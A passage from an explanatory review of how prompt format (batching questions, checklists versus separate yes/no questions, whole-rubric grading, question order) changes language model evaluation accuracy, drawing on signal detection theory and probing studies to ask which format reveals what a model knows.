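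Both results have the same likely explanation. A yes/no question about A doesn't mention C, so C can't change the answer. But the question doesn't mention B either, so the model can't look for whatever distinguishes A from B. Suppose a customer writes, "My new card still hasn't come," and the labels include "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate". Both are about waiting for a card, and asked separately, the model might give one a "yes" probability of 90% and the other 92%. If it sees both labels, it can notice that the customer is reporting a delay, not asking how long delivery takes. (This example is invented, and the study didn't test how Jev arrives at its probabilities.)

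The number of options matters too, since each additional wrong option could outscore the right one. For example, on the texts with a plausible rival label, Kev-4B, a smaller model that scores every option separately, was slightly more accurate than Jev when there were two options (74.7% against 72.9%). With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the text, Kev-4B was less accurate than Jev (57.8% against 62.7%).

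Language models may depend on the list even more than Jev does. The experimenters also put all the options in a prompt for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model, and measured the probability it gave each label. Adding one option shifted the log odds by 0.70 to 1.10. Decision models and language models seem more alike in other respects. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares them as judges in twelve bias tests. Beyond what chance would produce, the changes made to test for bias altered 11.5% of verdicts for the median decision model and 9.7% for the median language model from 2026.

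Still, the loss of 8.7 points may not carry over to a list of attributes. Jev writes no text, so it can't end a list too early, and its earlier answers can't influence its later ones. Each text also had only one right label, which only needed the highest "yes" probability. If a wrong label scored even slightly higher, the whole answer was wrong. For the penguin, several attributes are true, so the model must judge each one separately, and more than one high "yes" probability can be correct.

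## Does putting several questions in one prompt change the answers by itself?

Itemised replies and separate yes/no questions both require a verdict on every attribute, so comparing them isolates the effect of putting the questions in one prompt. For simple questions, this usually raises or lowers average accuracy by only a few points. The losses are larger when each question needs a lot of reasoning.

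### Labelling texts in batches

*Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2025) tested seven models, all now old, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4, on six standard classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or the topic of a news story. The models' average accuracy was 75.5% with one text per prompt and 72.3% when a prompt contained several texts and required a label for each. GPT-4 kept at least 90% of its single-text accuracy in every test, while GPT-3.5 did so in 57% of them.

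In the next test, the models saw the same batches but, instead of labelling each text, had to write the numbers of the texts that belonged under each label. Accuracy fell by a further 12.1 points when one prompt asked for the lists for all the labels, and by 32.0 points when each label had its own prompt. Sharing a prompt therefore lowered these models' accuracy by about 3 points, much less than the switch from labelling texts to selecting them.

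The 32-point loss partly reflects the scoring. A text counts as correct only if it appears in the right list and in no other. When each label has its own prompt, the prompt doesn't include the model's earlier placements, so the model can easily put a text in two lists or in none. If there are two labels and the model handles a given text correctly 80% of the time on each prompt, independently, it gets both right only 64% of the time.

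The models had trouble judging the texts and selecting the numbers at the same time. When Wang and colleagues replaced each news story with its correct topic and asked for the numbers again, Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made almost no mistakes, so selecting the numbers was not difficult by itself. In a further test, each prompt contained ten texts and a worked example, and the models had to label every text before writing the lists. The table gives accuracy in percent.

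| Reply | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label for every text | 81.9 | 79.4 | 74.3 |
| Lists for all labels in one prompt | 78.8 | 72.9 | 65.1 |
| The same, after labelling every text | 81.8 | 79.2 | 66.1 |
| One prompt per label | 66.3 | 59.4 | 45.5 |
| The same, after labelling every text | 71.8 | 67.1 | 48.6 |

When one prompt asked for all the lists, labelling each text first removed nearly all of the loss for the two strongest models. Their selection errors seem to have come mainly from not labelling the texts beforehand. The average gain was much smaller, and Mixtral 8x7B did worse with the extra step.

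Selection worked better overall on a grammar task with two worked examples and five sentences per prompt, where the models listed the sentences that fit each label instead of labelling each sentence. The size of the loss also may not carry over to a test of attributes, which has many questions about one item, because these batches had one question about many texts.

### Less reasoning for each question

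Newer models usually reason in writing before they answer, and putting several questions in one prompt can change how much they reason about each one. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, measured this in seven open models and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they selected questions it had answered correctly in all three separate attempts. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these questions, unchanged, in one prompt and had the model answer them all.

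They scored each question individually, so a longer prompt couldn't lower the score just by giving the model more chances to make a mistake. For the comparison, they also asked each selected question on its own again, because a model can get a question right three times by luck.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, every model was less accurate when several questions shared a prompt. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points with ten questions per prompt. Nearly all the responses stayed well within the length limit, so the limit doesn't explain the drop.

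To look for the cause, Li and colleagues gave each question a tag, such as Q01, which let them work out how much of the reasoning concerned each one. They could do this only for the open models. Write $T_i(k)$ for the number of reasoning tokens that the model spends on question $i$ when $k$ questions share the prompt. The share of the reasoning that remains is roughly

$$r_i(k)=\frac{T_i(k)}{T_i(1)}\approx k^{m}.$$

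The median value of $m$ across models and datasets was −0.54. With ten questions in a prompt, each question therefore gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone ($10^{-0.54}\approx 0.29$), and the total is about 2.9 times the amount for a single question. With three questions, each would get about 55%, and with twenty, about 20%.

Batching shortens the reasoning on long and short questions by about the same share, but that can leave too little for some questions and enough for others. In an invented example, a model asked one question at a time spends 1,000 tokens on a question that needs 200, and 8,000 on a harder one that needs 5,000. In a batch of ten, it spends 290 and about 2,300, so it fails only the harder question. In the experiments, questions that took long reasoning when asked alone lost more accuracy in most cases.

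Li and colleagues also asked each question alone and cut off the reasoning at about the length it had reached in the batch. Accuracy again fell further as the limit became tighter, especially on questions with long reasoning, which supports the idea that shorter reasoning causes the errors. The test only approximates a shared prompt, in which the model can plan to be brief, and stopping the model mid-reasoning lowered accuracy more.

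The next table covers all the questions in seven of the datasets, including those that a model did not always answer correctly when asked them one at a time. It compares asking one question per prompt with asking six randomly chosen questions together. The figures are averages over eight models for GPQA-Diamond and over six or seven for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Tokens per question, alone | Accuracy alone (%) | Change in a batch of six (points) |
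|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 5,802 | 64.7 | −10.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 3,329 | 95.3 | −5.7 |
| Integrals | 2,416 | 98.3 | −2.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | 1,188 | 82.9 | −7.5 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 952 | 94.0 | −2.3 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense yes/no questions) | 503 | 66.9 | +2.4 |
| OneWordQA (short factual questions) | 349 | 86.6 | +1.9 |

Accuracy rose on the two datasets that need the least reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest that models tend to reason more than such questions require. But the length of the reasoning only roughly predicts the change in accuracy. Accuracy falls three times as much on the exam questions as on the integrals, though the exam questions take half as many tokens.

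Claude Opus 5's accuracy on all the GPQA-Diamond questions fell from 89.5% to 88.7% in batches of six, a much smaller loss than the 7 points above. The smaller batch is probably one reason. Another is that the 7-point loss was measured on questions the model nearly always answers correctly alone, so accuracy had almost no room to rise. The full set also includes questions that the model often misses alone, and batching can help with those. The 7-point figure therefore measures how reliably a model keeps answers it can normally give, not how far a benchmark score would drop.

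Models also differ in how much their reasoning shrinks. For Qwen3.8 27B, the newest of the open models, the median *m* was −0.15, which leaves about 71% of the reasoning in a batch of ten. The questions most affected also mostly differ between models. Losses on individual questions had a correlation of 0.81 between batch sizes for a single model, but only 0.24 between models. Batching can therefore change which of two models does better on a particular question, even if both lose the same amount on average.

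Some failures in a batch are formatting errors or missing answers rather than reasoning errors. One of the small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 81.5% to 28.6% on OneWordQA because it often ignored the required answer format. The average in the table excludes this model. On a set of math olympiad qualifying problems, models sometimes returned fewer answers than there were questions. Even an itemised reply can omit verdicts, so an evaluator should count missing verdicts separately from wrong ones.

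### Can shorter reasoning be better?

Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, found the same shortening in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Across 13 benchmarks, batches of 15 questions reduced average reasoning per question from 2,950 tokens to 710, but accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. On GPQA questions, R1 improved from 80% to 91%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the small models trained on R1's reasoning lost 13 to 26 points on such questions in batches of six.

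The difference may partly come from how the models failed when they were given only one question. Srivastava and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of tokens before giving one. They describe cases in which a model had already found the right answer but kept doubting it until the tokens ran out. Putting several questions in one prompt can prevent this, and scores then improve because the model finishes its reply, not because it judges better.

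The improvement is also uneven. More than a third of R1's average gain comes from one benchmark, SciTab, where R1 rose from 71% to 97% and o1 only from 70% to 71%. Each benchmark has 100 questions, so chance could explain many of the smaller changes.

The amount of reasoning each attribute needs probably matters more than the number of attributes in the prompt. A model needs hardly any reasoning to tell whether a penguin has feathers, so ten such attributes can probably share a prompt without loss. Checking whether a proof covers every case takes much more reasoning. If the typical exponent applied, putting that attribute in a list of ten would leave it with 29% of the reasoning it would get alone, and an itemised reply could make the model look worse on the hardest attributes.

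Still, the questions in Li and colleagues' batches were unrelated. Attributes of one item often depend on the same text, which a model may need to analyze only once, so some of the missing reasoning could be unnecessary repetition.

An evaluator can vary the batch size by question. Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy each question lost in batches, then put the robust questions in large batches and the fragile ones in small batches or alone. This saved 43% of the tokens on average without lowering accuracy, excluding the olympiad problems, where the method kept nearly every question separate. But the measurements take many runs, and a simple predictor saved no meaningful number of tokens for Claude Opus 5 on GPQA-Diamond.

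### Marking a whole rubric at once

Rubric grading is closer to an attribute check because all the criteria concern the same submission. Rao and Callison-Burch had three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, grade 1,021 submissions both with all the criteria in one prompt and with a separate prompt for each criterion. The submissions came from nine sets with human judgments, including chemistry answers, chatbot replies and essays by language learners. In both formats, the models had to give a verdict and an explanation for every criterion.

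They preferred separate marking because of the risk of halo effects between criteria, which psychologists described in human raters as early as 1920. If these effects were common, marking the whole rubric at once should lower accuracy. The table shows what changed when the graders did this, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Grader | Accuracy, all nine sets (points) | Accuracy without the learner essays (points) | Cost |
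|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | +1.5 (0.4 to 2.6) | −0.5 (−1.9 to 0.8) | −45% |
| Gemini | +1.4 (0.5 to 2.3) | −0.7 (−1.6 to 0.3) | −44% |
| DeepSeek | +0.3 (−0.7 to 1.4) | +1.2 (−0.1 to 2.5) | −19% |

In 27 comparisons (three graders on nine sets), whole-rubric marking was more accurate in 13, less accurate in 11 and equally accurate in 3. The interval for the difference excluded zero in only four. In those four, whole-rubric marking raised accuracy on the learner essays by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini, but lowered it by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to questions and by 4.5 for Gemini on assistant replies. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only the gains on the essays remained significant in the main test.

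The chemistry answers and a set of health conversations are the best match for attributes because their criteria are yes/no. On these, the change ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 2.2, and the data make a difference of more than 5 points unlikely in all six comparisons.

These results don't rule out a halo effect. All three graders marked the learner essays far too harshly, so a halo that raised the marks would look like an improvement. Luna's marks averaged 1.28 levels below the human ones with separate marking and 1.05 below with the whole rubric, and it still matched the human mark exactly only about 20% of the time.

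Luna also became more accurate on syntax, vocabulary and phraseology, but its accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6% to 32.6%. That could happen if its marks for different criteria moved closer together. To test for a halo effect, an evaluator would need to check whether marks on different criteria correlate more strongly when the grader gives them together, and whether they then correlate more strongly than human marks do.

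Although accuracy was similar in the two modes, 24.3% of Luna's verdicts, 11.6% of Gemini's and 22.6% of DeepSeek's changed between them. Some of this is ordinary variation. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated a sample of the whole-rubric requests exactly, 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts changed, respectively. On that sample, changing the mode altered more verdicts than repeating the request did, by 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points. The researchers ran the two modes eight days apart, so changes to the models could account for part of this difference.

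The changes can affect a comparison of graders even when most of them cancel out. On the long answers, Luna was about 6 points more accurate than DeepSeek when they marked each rubric item separately. When they marked the whole rubric in one prompt, DeepSeek was about 1.5 points ahead. That lead is too small to mean much, but accuracy would no longer be a reason to choose Luna.

Marking whole rubrics took 1,021 requests instead of 5,003, but the cost fell by less than half. Output accounts for most of the cost, and part of it is the explanation a grader still has to write for each criterion. Two of the providers also charge less for repeated instructions at the start of a prompt, so sending them fewer times saves less. Luna used about half as many reasoning tokens, and the other two graders used about two thirds as many. With an average of 4.9 criteria per submission, the typical exponent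 from Li and colleagues implies a drop to about 42%. Reasoning therefore fell roughly as expected for Luna and less than expected for the others, without an overall loss of accuracy.

Combining questions adds the risk that a single failed request loses several answers. Five failed whole-rubric requests to DeepSeek lost 24 verdicts, while nine failed requests in the separate mode lost only nine.

### Earlier answers and the order of the questions

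Experimenters can isolate the influence of a model's earlier answers by controlling them. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, using older models that take images as well as text. They marked five objects in each image and had the model choose a class for each from a list of 50. The model named the objects either one per prompt or all five in one reply. In a third version, the software replaced each answer with the correct one before the model continued. The results below are percent accuracies for LLaVA-13B on images from datasets that developers use for training.

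| Method | Five different classes | Five objects of one class |
|---|---|---|
| One object per prompt | 23.9 | 80.6 |
| All five in one reply | 12.6 | 67.6 |
| All five, with earlier answers corrected | 16.0 | 94.3 |

When the objects were all different, correcting the model's earlier answers recovered only about 3 of the 11 points it had lost, so most of the loss must have come from something other than its earlier mistakes. When the objects were all the same, correcting the earlier answers raised accuracy above the level for single objects, because the model could just repeat the previous answer. But Chen and colleagues also found that after four objects of one class, models were more likely to misname a fifth from another class. A run of "No" answers might similarly make a model more likely to answer "No" again, though their experiment didn't test yes/no answers. An evaluator can check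 for this by shuffling the attributes and repeating the test.

Unlike some models, GPT-4o did better with several objects. It correctly identified 71.3% of randomly chosen objects when it named all five together and 60.8% when it named them separately.

Answers that influence each other may also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. In Lei and Cooper's experiments, models received two points on an unknown curve and partial information about its type, then predicted its values at other points. When a model predicted all the values in one reply, the values formed a more coherent curve, but they were less faithful to the two given points and satisfied the description of the curve less often. Lei and Cooper attribute this to errors carrying forward from one value to the next.

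A warning that the two points didn't determine the curve also had much less effect when a model gave its predictions together in a single reply. When it made them separately, the warning made its repeated answers vary more where several curves were possible. The separate predictions still tended to line up as coherent curves, although the model couldn't see its other predictions, so consistent answers don't prove that a model used one to arrive at another. These experiments included older models such as GPT-4o, without step-by-step reasoning.

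An earlier answer can sometimes help a model predict a later one. For example, how important religion is to someone can help predict their view of same-sex marriage. *SCBO*, the method for simulated surveys described earlier, depends on such connections. Li and colleagues, a different group from the one that measured reasoning length, put related questions in one prompt, with the easier ones first. With four models, accuracy generally improved over one question per prompt, and token use fell by more than half. But each batch also gave the model more of the respondent's known answers. When the same number of known answers is retrieved for each question, a prompt with ten questions can contain up to ten times as many as a prompt with one. The improvement therefore can't show how much the model's own earlier answers helped.

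A direct way to test whether an answer depends on the other questions in the prompt is to keep one question fixed and change only the questions around it. Feng (2026) did this in *JevBench* with 21 openly released decision models. Feng asked a question alone, reversed the order of the batch, asked the same question twice, replaced the other questions and changed the batch size. A model passed a test if its probabilities shifted by no more than 0.05. Nineteen models passed every test. The table gives the percentage of tests that the other two passed.

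| Change to the batch | OpenThai-SystemOne | Bespoke-Nimble-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked alone | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Order reversed | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| Question asked twice | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| Other questions replaced | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Batch size changed | 100.0 | 58.3 |

Each model's failures result from its design. OpenThai-SystemOne reads all the questions as one sequence, so its answer to a question depends on the questions before it. Adding questions at the end doesn't change the earlier answers, but a question asked twice can get a different answer the second time. Every prompt for Bespoke-Nimble-9B contains all the questions, so any of them can affect each answer.

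The scores for reversed order were very low partly because the test was stricter. A reversed batch failed if any of its 8 to 12 questions shifted too far, while the test of a question asked alone checked only that question. Still, some shifts were very large. In the worst case, reordering the batch moved more than 90% of the probability in one of Bespoke-Nimble-9B's answers.

Despite this dependence, Bespoke-Nimble-9B correctly answered 89.1% of the questions with known answers in their original batches, almost the best result of the 21 models. An evaluator who ran the test once, in one order, would have seen no sign of a problem.

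The 19 perfect scores come from models that process each question independently. Feng didn't test general-purpose language models. These process an itemised reply as a single sequence, much as OpenThai-SystemOne processes its questions.

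## Which format shows what the model knows?

Neither format shows this directly. If a model answers "yes" to a yes/no question about "lays eggs" but leaves it out of a checklist, there are three possible explanations. The model may lack the fact and have guessed "yes". It may have the fact but need stronger evidence to select an attribute from a list. Or the list may add a task that the model performs badly, such as deciding when to stop.

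Each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers. If the model lacks the facts, it will say yes to true attributes hardly more often than to false ones in any format. If only the threshold for saying yes differs between formats, the format with more hits will also have more false alarms. If the list adds a difficult task, the model will distinguish true attributes from false ones less well with the list, and removing that task should help. GPT-4, for example, recovered nearly all its lost accuracy when it labelled every text before writing its lists.

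We can't tell these cases apart by recall alone. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a pilot test in which four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a human or an AI. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had written the AI messages. No model identified more than 16% of the AI messages as AI under any prompt wording.

The models also rated their confidence, which lets the messages be ranked by how AI-like each model rated them. The *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen AI message ranks as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance. Depending on the prompt, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.90 for Opus 4.6 and between 0.20 and 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini. Opus 4.6's ratings separated the two groups fairly well, though it rarely answered "AI". GPT-5.4-mini tended to rank the human messages as more AI-like. A lower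 threshold for answering "AI" would have helped Opus 4.6, but it couldn't have helped GPT-5.4-mini, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the messages.

### Separating discrimination from the threshold

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to study uncertain judgments. It measures discrimination and the threshold separately. The theory assumes that the model has some evidence for each attribute, usually more for true attributes than for false ones, though the two ranges overlap. The model affirms every attribute whose evidence exceeds the threshold.

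Discrimination, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence for true and for false attributes, in standard deviations. The threshold, $c$, is the distance from the midpoint between those averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas. With $H$ for the hit rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate,

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}.$$

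The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, $z(0.50)=0$, $z(0.84)\approx 1$ and $z(0.07)\approx -1.5$. The threshold is strict when $c$ is positive and lenient when $c$ is negative.

In the invented example below, a model discriminates between true and false attributes equally well in both formats but uses a stricter threshold for the checklist. Each item has four true and six false attributes.

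| | Checklist | Separate yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| $d'$ | 0 − (−1.48) ≈ 1.5 | 0.99 − (−0.50) ≈ 1.5 |
| $c$ | 0.74 | −0.25 |
| Average hits, misses and false alarms per item | 2.00, 2.00, 0.42 | 3.36, 0.64, 1.86 |
| F1 | 4 / 6.42 = 0.62 | 6.72 / 9.22 = 0.73 |
| Precision | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Per-attribute accuracy | 0.76 | 0.75 |

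As in the penguin example, the yes/no questions give a higher F1 and the checklist gives higher precision. But the model separates true attributes from false ones equally well in both formats.

The averages that Xu and colleagues report for *SATA-BENCH* give rough estimates of $d'$ and $c$ for real models. With separate questions instead of the joint condition, Phi3-7B's $d'$ rose only from about 1.5 to 1.75, while $c$ fell from 1.1 to 0.3, so most of its large gain in recall came from a lower threshold. Bloomz-7B's $d'$ fell from about 1.0 to 0.1, so its yes/no answers hardly distinguished right options from wrong ones. Its answers in the joint condition contained more information, which suggests that the yes/no format, rather than the joint one, made the task harder for this model.

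Dong and colleagues found a similar contrast between two models on a test of when to use a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), which is the average of a model's accuracy on cases that called for the tool and its accuracy on cases that didn't. But Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

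They also tested whether they could move the threshold alone. They shifted a model's internal activations toward answering "yes", then trained an unmodified copy of the model to imitate the result. They did this with four models and tested them on six other benchmarks. The threshold moved toward acting in all 23 model-benchmark combinations they scored. The AUC, which they could calculate on five of the benchmarks, stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

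### When these measures mislead

The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for true and false attributes. If the spread for true attributes is 1.5 times as large, a strict threshold could give a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.07, so the calculated $d'$ would be 1.5. A threshold one standard deviation lower (measured on the false attributes) would give rates of 0.75 and 0.31, and the calculated $d'$ would fall to 1.2, although only the threshold had changed. The AUC avoids this problem, but it requires probabilities or confidence ratings, which a plain checklist reply doesn't contain.

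Small samples cause a different problem. In the penguin example, the checklist reply had no false alarms, and $z(0)$ is minus infinity. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. After this correction, the checklist has a $d'$ of 1.5 and a $c$ of 0.7, and the yes/no replies have a $d'$ of 1.6 and a $c$ of −0.5. These values are consistent with one model using two thresholds, but ten attributes are far too few to establish that.

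A list can also break the assumption that the model compares every attribute with one threshold. Suppose the model with the lenient threshold above overlooks 40% of the attributes in a list at random. Its hit rate falls to 0.50, the same as with the strict threshold, but its false-alarm rate falls only to 0.19, and $d'$ drops to 0.9. We can therefore detect the problem from the false alarms. We can't if the model names its most certain attributes first and then stops too soon, because the counts are then the same as with a strict threshold.

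A model's threshold can also change from one test to another. Dong and colleagues measured thresholds with questions about physical tools, such as whether to use a humidifier in a damp room, and found a correlation of −0.01 with the same models' thresholds on the software tool test. A preference for a particular answer word can also look like a strict or lenient threshold. When Dong and colleagues reversed the wording for 16 models that had seemed strict or lenient, a preference for "No" explained nearly all the strictness of four models, while the other twelve remained strict without it.

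Signal detection can show that discrimination differs between formats, but not which result counts as knowledge. There are at least four ways to decide, and they lead to different conclusions about, for example, a model that leaves "lays eggs" out of its list but affirms it in three of four yes/no wordings.

### Knowledge as the best result of any fair prompt

On this account, the model knows that penguins lay eggs, because it answers correctly under some prompts. The best argument for this view is that a model can fail for many reasons, but there are few ways other than knowledge to get a hard-to-guess answer right.

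Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* to define when a model has *encoded* a fact. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the passage leading up to each one. In one task the model completed the sentence, and in the other it answered a question about the fact. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers were right in at least one task. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But when asked about the facts without the passage and without step-by-step reasoning, they couldn't reliably recall 25% to 33% of them. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

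These facts were mostly names, dates and places, which are hard to guess. Answers to yes/no questions are easy to guess, so the same rule would greatly overstate how many attributes the model knows. A model that guessed at random would be right at least once for 75% of the attributes if the evaluator asked about each one in two ways. The best prompt therefore has to be the one that best separates true attributes from false ones, so the evaluator needs to ask about both.

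Choosing the best of many prompts can also raise measured accuracy by chance. If a model guesses on 100 balanced yes/no questions, its accuracy with the best of 20 prompts will be about 59% on average. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

Deciding which prompts are fair is harder. The Wikipedia passages in Calderon and colleagues' tasks help a model a great deal, although they leave out the answer. Telling models how many options were correct also helped them a great deal on *SATA-BENCH*, but whether they know that number is part of what the evaluator wanted to find out.

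### Knowledge as agreement across prompts

Calderon and colleagues define more strictly when a model *knows* a fact. The model must answer each of four questions about the fact correctly more than half the time. Two ask for one half of the fact and two for the other, such as which band first played at a certain club and where that band first played. By this standard, the model that affirms "lays eggs" in only three of four wordings doesn't know it. The argument for this standard is that users don't know which wording will work, so they can't rely on a fact that appears only with the right one.

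Set membership shows how demanding this standard is. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether a word or number belonged to a short list in the same prompt. They used 22 sets of four elements in every possible order, with 2,880 prompt templates in plain English and Python code. In some questions they removed one element and asked about it, and in others they asked about an element from a different set. Each model answered 8,709,120 questions, for a total of more than 60 million.

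The prompt contained all the information needed, so missing facts can't explain the errors. Accuracy ranged from 94.7% for Llama 3.2 3B to 99.9% for Qwen2.5 32B. But with one template, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered that "East" wasn't in the list "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" and answered incorrectly when the order was "Hearts, Spades, Clubs". Most models were also more likely to wrongly say that an element was in the set if the researchers had removed it from the set than if it was unrelated (1.5% versus 0.6% for Llama 3.1 8B).

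Different wordings caused errors in different models. Some models did better when the set came before the question and others when it came after. In one family of 480 English templates, none produced perfect answers from all seven models. A comparison that uses one wording can therefore favor one model by accident, even on a task this simple.

Yet a few errors in thousands of answers are weak evidence that a model can't tell whether "East" is in a list of card suits. If a model is right 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 89% chance of being right in all 24 orders of a set, but only a 9% chance of being right in all 480 wordings. If an evaluator requires every answer to be right, whether the model is credited with knowing something depends on how many prompts the evaluator tries. Requiring a fixed share of right answers, such as 95%, avoids this.

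A more serious objection is that a model's answers can be consistent but wrong. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produce something and then judge it in a separate prompt. In one test, a model named an example of a concept and listed several of its attributes, then answered whether the example had all of them. Agreement averaged 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the models rejected their own lists about 11% of the time. Gemini 2.5, for instance, described a line on a soccer field and then answered that the line did not have all the attributes in the description.

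The models whose answers were more consistent also repeated more medical mistakes that clinicians had identified, even after Mancoridis and Hitzig accounted for medical exam scores. The comparison included only ten models, and within a single model, consistency didn't predict which medical concepts would cause mistakes. A tendency to answer "yes" could also explain part of the result. In ten of the twelve tests, "yes" was always the consistent answer, so a model whose output was always "yes" would have got a perfect score on them.

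Training a model to be consistent across formats can make it less accurate. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared how likely a model was to complete a sentence with a certain word and how strongly it affirmed the same claim in a yes/no question. For category membership, such as whether a bee is an insect, the two scores correlated at 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. Training the model to rank its yes/no answers in the same order as its completions raised the correlation to 0.94 but lowered the AUC of the yes/no answers from 0.970 to 0.935, so the yes/no answer had been the better one in some of the disagreements.

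### Knowledge as what the internal states contain

Ma and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a model's later labels. A researcher can also use one to predict from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. This has the advantage of bypassing the reply, so the model doesn't have to select anything, stop at the right point or choose between "yes" and "no".

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge in a way that applies equally to probes and replies. It pairs every right answer to a question with every wrong one and measures the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Two right and four wrong answers gave eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's probability of writing each answer ordered 3 of the 8 pairs correctly, its probability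 of calling the answer true ordered 5, and a probe ordered all 8.

They repeated this with about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score based on the model's output (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 7.2% of the questions, the model never wrote a right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones. Whether the model called an answer true or false was also a better guide to what it knew than its probability of writing that answer, in every model and for every type of question. This favors yes/no questions over asking a model to recall answers, but it may not apply to checklists, which already contain the answers.

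The gap varies widely between subjects. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to predict the right option from a model's internal state just before it answered. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent and the probe's advantage in percentage points for some of their tests.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe's advantage | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's advantage |
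|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |
| GSM8k (school math) | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
| MMLU STEM (exam questions) | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3 | −0.3 | 75.7 | 0.0 |

On the ordinary tests of knowledge, the probes found almost nothing that the models' answers didn't already show. The large gaps are on tests where right answers may follow a pattern that a probe can learn from its training examples. For example, about half of the questions on stereotypes don't give enough information, so the right answer is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases, compared with 38% to 51% for the probes. Park and colleagues suggest that models override what they have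 encoded because they are biased toward definite answers. But the probes were trained on labelled examples from the same test, so they may partly have learned how often "undetermined" is right, which would give them a better threshold for choosing it without revealing any hidden knowledge.

Laubrock's main experiments show both the strength and the weakness of probes. In one, six base models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several models made little use of this information in their answers. Further training mostly fixed the answers, so the probes had found information that a model could use.

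In another experiment, probes could distinguish German texts written by humans from those written by AI. But so could a simple classifier that only counted words and pairs of words, which we wouldn't normally describe as knowing who wrote a text. A probe can show that a model's internal state contains the necessary information without showing that the model uses it to answer the question. Probing also requires access to internal states, which evaluators don't have for most commercial models.

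### A separate quantity for each format

On the remaining account, the formats need not measure the same thing. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) argues that recognizing a right answer and producing one are separate skills, and that multiple-choice tests measure only recognition. The paper estimates that just 7.2% of the requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare answers. A test meant to predict how well a model will do a job should use the format of that job.

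When a model has to produce an answer, the right answers also compete with each other for probability, as the names in a list do. In *RankAlign*, Gemma-2-2B answered that a poodle is a mammal but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as the next word after "A poodle is a kind of", where "dog" is also right. For this reason, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) treats the model's yes/no verdict on an answer, rather than its probability of producing that answer, as the model's belief.

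Competition can't explain every conflict, though. The same model was most likely to complete "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. Skill in one format also doesn't guarantee skill in another. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, found that models better at producing answers weren't always better at checking them. OpenAI's o3, for example, was better at checking than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

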